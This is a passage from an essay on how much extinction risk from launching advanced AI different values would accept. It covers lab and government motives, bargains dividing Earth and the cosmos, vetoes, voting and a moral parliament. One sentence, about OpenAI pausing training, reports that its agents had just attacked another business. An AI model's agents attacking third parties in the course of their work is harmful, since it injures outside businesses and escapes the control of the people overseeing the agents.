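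The most extreme scope-sensitive position would be to settle the universe at once, whatever the harm. *Replication Ethics* (2017) reports that some people, though probably few, believe humanity must colonise as much of the cosmos as possible, as fast as possible, even at great sacrifice. It is hard to find prominent people who defend this as a reason to hurry AI. Tyler John accepted a 99.9 percent risk of extinction in a hypothetical choice about whose values would control the universe, but that is different from recommending an early launch. Even Bostrom, who in 2003 calculated the lives lost to delay, concluded from his calculation that safety should come first.

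People who care most about the far future often urge delay, while concern for people alive today leads some to urge speed and others, like Amodei, to urge caution. A person's view of whose lives count doesn't predict their position well unless we also know how dangerous they think AI is and what they expect a delay to achieve.

Governments more often talk about who will win. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". These replies suggest that each government would put a low value on a future the other controlled, which is enough to favour racing even for someone with modest wants. They don't show how much good either government expects from a vast future. The rivalry has not prevented all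 cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Could it be profit, status or national rivalry?

Leaders may also have unstated motives. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* points out that Amodei made his appeal while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes that some readers dismissed it as marketing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the appeal.

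Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. If he is right, a company that cared only about profit could support the plan too, since a leader keeps its lead when everyone slows down equally. In September, Anthropic committed to only the plan's first step without waiting for others, which is to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. It did not commit to limiting its pace alone. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices would be stronger evidence of its values than its support for the plan, if outsiders could check how much it gave up.

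Continuing to build AI is also weak evidence that a company's leaders are happy with the risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who would each do better if all of them slowed down, but who fear being the only one to do so. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A company gives up more by pausing than by publicly endorsing a slowdown, so a pause is stronger evidence of its leaders' concern. But OpenAI may also have been protecting its reputation, since its agents had just attacked another business.

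Individuals sometimes make larger personal sacrifices. In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic because he thought there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Resigning is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter with 1,200 colleagues, which might even improve the signer's standing. But people with very different values could share his belief about the danger, so his resignation is evidence of that belief rather than of his values.

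A survey could separate these motives by telling people the probability of catastrophe and changing one other feature of the choice at a time. The table shows how each change should affect the highest risk they would accept in a now-or-never launch.

| Change in the question | Ada | Ben | Counts only years for the living | Wants profit, status or national victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success brings ten times today's resources instead of twice | rises from 50% to 90% | rises from 5% to 9% | no change | depends on who gets them |
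| Success gives people now alive 120 more years instead of 60 | little change | depends on whether long life is among his wants | rises from 33% to 67% | little change |
| A rival launches instead, with the same risk and results for everyone | no change | no change | no change | falls |

The last row matters because people often defend national rivalry by saying the other side would use AI badly. If a respondent believes the results would be the same whichever side launches but still objects to the rival's launch, that defence cannot fully explain the objection. This test works only if respondents accept the stated probabilities, so researchers should also ask what risk they expect and whether they believe the promised benefits.

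Researchers could compare the anonymous answers of people inside the companies with public statements, and the answers of employees who hold shares with those of employees who have sold them. Following the same people over time would be more informative. If their preferred speed changed when they sold their shares but their estimate of the risk did not, money would be a likely explanation. If both changed after an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, new beliefs would be a better explanation.

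## Can the two kinds of value agree on a level of risk?

A failed launch would kill both Ada and Ben, so they could not divide the risk of extinction between them as they could divide the galaxies. Any bargain therefore has to settle which gambles each may take as well as who gets which resources.

### The Earth-and-cosmos bargain

Dividing the resources looks fairly easy. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and a region around it for humans and other existing life, and using the rest of the reachable universe to create as much moral value as possible. They leave the boundary open, but note that even a whole galaxy would be a tiny part of the total. In 2014, Bostrom had proposed keeping the Milky Way for people and turning other galaxies into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. On Ord's figures, Ada would lose about as much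 value by giving up one galaxy as by delaying space settlement for four months.

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay about a similar arrangement, illustrates how much both sides could gain. Suppose the resources near Earth are worth 100 to Ben and 1 to Ada, while the distant ones are worth 1 to Ben and 100 to Ada. If each gets half of everything, each has 50.5, but if Ben gets the near resources and Ada the distant ones, each has 100. Nash bargaining, a standard method that selects the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains, leads to the second split.

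This division alone would not protect Ben, since Ada could still take a gamble that destroyed his region along with hers. An online proposal therefore adds a promise, illustrated with two alien species that share a planet. The paperclip-maximisers choose the lottery with the highest expected number of paperclips, while the teacup-protectors choose the one most likely to preserve a single sacred teacup. Under their bargain, the paperclip-maximisers may colonise the cosmos if they leave the teacup-protectors a sphere around the home planet, perhaps 100 light years across, and promise to do nothing that endangers the cup. They would have to refuse, for example, a lottery with a 60 percent chance of doubling the universe and a 40 percent chance of destroying it.

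### What restraint is worth

Suppose each species owns half the universe, and winning the lottery would double what each owns. If today's universe counts as 1, the paperclip-maximisers expect 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from the lottery and 0.5 from doing nothing. Without a bargain, they gamble, and the teacup has a 60 percent chance of surviving. If the teacup-protectors give them nearly all of the other half in return for safety, both sides gain, because the paperclip-maximisers have almost 1 for certain and the teacup is safe.

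The teacup-protectors need not give so much. A tenth of the universe would compensate the paperclip-maximisers for forgoing the lottery, so the share handed over could be anything from 0.1 to almost 0.5. But the more the paperclip-maximisers already own, the more they lose by holding back and the less the teacup-protectors have to offer them in return.

| Share the paperclip-maximisers own | What they expect from the lottery | Smallest payment for restraint | Most the others can pay |
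|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 83% | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 1.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Above about 83 percent, the paperclip-maximisers would prefer the lottery to the whole universe, so no bargain is possible. The teacup-protectors should therefore negotiate early. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that parties competing for power may expect more from a compromise than from fighting until one of them takes everything. Once one side has clearly won, it has much less reason to compromise.

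The terms of the lottery matter too. If the paperclip-maximisers would own all of the second universe, they would average 0.9 from the lottery when starting with half, and the limit would fall from 83 to 67 percent. If they could play four times in a row, with each win doubling both sides' holdings, they would average 1.04, which is more than the others could offer, although the chance that anything survived would be only 13 percent. Each further round raises the average, as in the double-or-nothing game, so Ben may have enough to offer for one act of restraint but not for a permanent promise.

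Paying people not to gamble could also encourage bluffing. Ada would never take a lottery with a 40 percent chance of doubling the universe, because its average outcome is worse than what she already has. But if Ben would pay to prevent it, she might threaten to take it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes threats as a serious problem for any future that depends on bargaining. On many moral views, carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value. Ben should pay only to prevent gambles that Ada would really take, but he may struggle to tell which those are.

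If many people share Ben's values, each of them also has a reason to let the others pay, since Ada's restraint would protect them all. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes the same problem for other shared goods, and notes that governments have usually solved it by forcing people to contribute. Millions of independent communities with no common government would find it much harder to collect enough to pay Ada.

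### Buying a safer launch

Suppose that launching advanced AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, that success would multiply resources by a billion, and that Ada and Ben each own half of everything. Ben cannot offer Ada enough to make her agree never to launch, because she expects her half after a launch to be worth 450 million times today's world, and he has only half of today's world to give. He cannot offer her his half of the future resources either, because neither of them gets those resources without a launch.

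Ben can, however, get Ada to agree to a later launch by offering her a slightly larger share of the future. If the AI risk falls by 10 percent a year and other dangers add 0.1 percent a year, in the earlier models Ada launches after 22 years and Ben after 44. Waiting the extra 22 years would lower Ada's chance of a successful future from 96.9 to 95.6 percent. Ben could make up for this by raising her share of that future from 50 to 50.7 percent, and losing those galaxies would matter little to him. Both would then accept a launch at a risk of just under 0.1 percent. Ben would have too little to offer only if Ada already had a claim to more than about 98.7 percent of the future.

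Ada has much less to offer someone who refuses a now-or-never launch. Ben breaks even at a 10 percent risk, so Dan is a clearer example. He has the same kind of value but puts today's world at 98 percent of the ceiling, so he accepts a risk of at most 2 percent, however many galaxies Ada promises him.

### Do people know what they are selling?

One critic of the online proposal compared it to buying up the rivers around a village whose people do not know that a drought is coming. The villagers would sell cheaply and then depend on the buyer for water. The proposal's defender replied that the villagers lack a fact that would change their decision, whereas someone can know all the facts about distant galaxies and still not want them, and that it would be patronising to forbid such a person to trade.

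This reply works only if Ben knows the relevant facts. He may not realise that distant resources could one day lengthen or enrich his own life, in which case he is in much the same position as the villagers. Ada could tell him everything she knows before he sells. If he then raised his price, his ignorance had been keeping it low.

Some people also care about the stars without wanting to use them. Another critic of the proposal would let a buyer have one star, but would sell more only if the buyer credibly promised to leave the rest alone. Baum and Owe doubt that the whole cosmos should stay in its natural state, because they think a living planet like Earth is far more valuable than a dead one. But a protected region around Earth would not satisfy anyone who thinks the whole cosmos should be left alone.

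A harder question is whether Ada should bargain with Ben as he is or as he would be after long, well-informed reflection. Reflection might make him more like Cleo, who would accept a 90 percent risk in a now-or-never launch. According to *Stratified Utopia*, people may resist any process of reflection that could weaken their everyday values, such as the wish to protect their family. Forethought adds that if morality is subjective, people could reflect in many ways, depending on how much weight they gave to their first intuitions and which arguments they found persuasive. Whoever chose the method for Ben could then influence how much risk he appeared to accept.

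Using people's actual preferences avoids this danger. Ben can still raise his limit later if he changes his mind, unless caution turns into a permanent ban.

### Would the bargain last?

Ben's great-grandchildren might want the galaxies he sold. Children do not inherit their parents' values exactly, and Forethought points out that very rich people may already have enough of the things that satisfy them quickly. They could then value any further resources in proportion to the amount, as Ada does. A bargain made before people become rich may therefore leave their descendants feeling cheated.

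The bargain could let people move between the two regions and reserve some distant space for later generations from Earth. Reserving 1 percent of the reachable galaxies would give those generations about 200 million galaxies and reduce what Ada could achieve by 1 percent.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. Settlers who had filled the galaxies would be far stronger than the people on Earth. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that defending territory might be much easier than capturing it, but acknowledges that future powers might ignore a contract once their wants changed. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break. But that would not help with the first launch, because the promise has to hold before superintelligence exists. A court could not punish a developer whose breach had killed everyone, so Ben would need inspectors with the power to stop a forbidden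 launch.

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of an arrangement like this at about 5 percent. It gives a 75 percent chance that resources go to those who value them most, 50 percent that the two kinds of value have comparable influence, 45 percent that they still want different resources, and 30 percent that the division lasts. The essay describes these rough guesses as easy to revise. They cover only the division of resources, so the chance that people would also keep a promise about shared gambles must be lower.

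### Giving contented people a veto

People may have to set a risk limit without paying each other. If anyone content with the present could block a launch, the limit would be the lowest break-even risk in the group. Among Ada, Cleo and Dan, the lowest is Dan's 2 percent, so he would block a now-or-never launch with a 10 percent risk. Among billions of people, someone would refuse almost any risk, so giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban. Half the Australians in Noetel's survey refused a 1 percent risk. Letting a quarter of voters block a launch would be less extreme, but if voters answered as those Australians did, this rule would also block a launch with a 10 percent risk.

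A veto makes some sense for extinction because nobody could compensate Dan afterwards. But a veto on launching protects only people whom a launch would harm. People who expect to die of an illness that advanced AI might cure could ask for a veto on delay, and Ada could ask for one on any pause without an end date. Society cannot grant all these vetoes, so it would first have to decide which losses people may not impose on others without consent.

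The veto matters less if humanity can launch later. When the AI risk is 10 percent and falling by a tenth each year, Ada wants to wait too. Dan's veto would make no difference to her until the risk had dropped to about 1 percent. At that point she would want to launch, and he might still prefer to wait.

### Letting the majority decide

If everyone votes for launches whose risk is below their own limit and against those above it, a majority vote sets the group's limit at the median. For Ada, Cleo and Dan, the median is Cleo's 90 percent, so the 10 percent launch passes two votes to one. If another person like Dan took Cleo's place, the launch would fail.

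A simple vote doesn't account for how much each side stands to lose. Launching would lower Dan's expected value from 0.98 to 0.90, while never launching would deprive Ada of a 90 percent chance of nearly everything she hopes for. Forethought raises a similar worry, that a majority might ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. For example, a contented majority might forbid anyone to settle space, even if it would lose almost nothing by allowing it.

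A vote on the launch date could turn out differently. Starting from a 10 percent risk, someone who counted only years of life for people now alive would wait about five years at today's death rate, or not at all at Bostrom's higher rate. Ada would wait 22 years and Ben 44. Although Ada accepts the most extreme risks when the choice is now or never, she would be the moderate voter here. Her date would win if these three voted, because two of them would prefer it to any earlier date and two would prefer it to any later one.

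With other preferences, the result could depend on the order of the votes. Suppose a third of voters like an immediate launch best, then a pause, then a ban. Another third like a pause best, then a ban, then an immediate launch. The remaining third like a ban best, but think a pause would drive research into secret military projects, so they would rather launch immediately than pause. Two-thirds then prefer launching immediately to pausing, two-thirds prefer pausing to a ban, and two-thirds prefer a ban to launching immediately. Whoever decides which pair to vote on first can determine the outcome.

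### When one person is unsure which value is right

Many people are drawn to both Ada's values and Dan's. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss an attractive way for donors to handle this kind of uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*: donors divide their money in proportion to their confidence in each theory. For example, a donor with 60 percent confidence in one theory and 40 percent in another would split the money 60/40 between the best charity under each. An extinction risk can't be divided this way, because it applies to all of humanity.

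Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose that such a person imagine a parliament. If she is 60 percent confident in Dan's values and 40 percent in Ada's, Dan gets 60 delegates and Ada gets 40. The delegates bargain as though each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so the person never acts on an unpopular option by bad luck.

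The table shows how the delegates value the 10 percent launch and its alternatives, with success worth 1 and catastrophe worth 0. The values for the later launch are based on assumed risks of 2 percent for some other catastrophe during the wait and 1 percent at launch.

| Option | Value to Ada's delegates | Value to Dan's delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now at 10% risk | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Never launch | almost 0 | 0.98 |
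| Launch later at 1% risk | 0.97 | 0.97 |

If the choice is now or never, the delegates expect a 40 percent chance of a launch if they fail to agree. That chance is worth 0.36 to Ada's delegates and about 0.95 to Dan's. Agreeing to launch would raise the value for Ada's delegates by 0.54 and lower it for Dan's by only 0.05. Ada's delegates would therefore give up a lot on other questions to win this one, and the person might accept the 10 percent risk even though she thinks Dan is more likely to be right. If Ada's delegates had nothing to trade, Dan's would outvote them and the person would refuse the risk.

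A later launch makes compromise easier. Dan's delegates would lose less than 0.01 by agreeing to it, so even a small concession on another question could persuade them.

Other methods lead to more extreme answers. If she followed the theory she found most likely, then in a now-or-never choice she would refuse the 10 percent launch at 49 percent confidence in Ada's values but accept it at 51 percent. She could instead average each option's value across the two theories, weighted by her confidence in each. On the table's scale, she should then launch if she is more than about 8 percent confident in Ada's values. If today's world had the same score under both theories, a one in 11 billion chance that Ada is right would be enough. Newberry and Ord use the term "fanaticism" for this kind of domination by high stakes. Their parliament is less prone to it because each theory's number of delegates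 depends only on how likely that theory seems.

Ordinary votes in the parliament can produce circular majorities, and trading votes can also have strange results, as *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care* describes. Suppose the person once thought that the universe might support unlimited computation. Ada's delegates would have traded away their votes in a limited universe for more votes in an unlimited one, where they had far more to gain. If the person then learned that the universe was limited, Dan's delegates would hold nearly all the votes and refuse the 10 percent launch, even though her confidence in Ada's values had not changed.

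This puzzle made one commenter more sceptical of the moral parliament. A possible solution is to hold the delegates only to the deals they would have made if they had known what the person knows now. If Ada's delegates had known that the universe was limited, they would never have sold their votes, so they would still have all 40 to bargain with.
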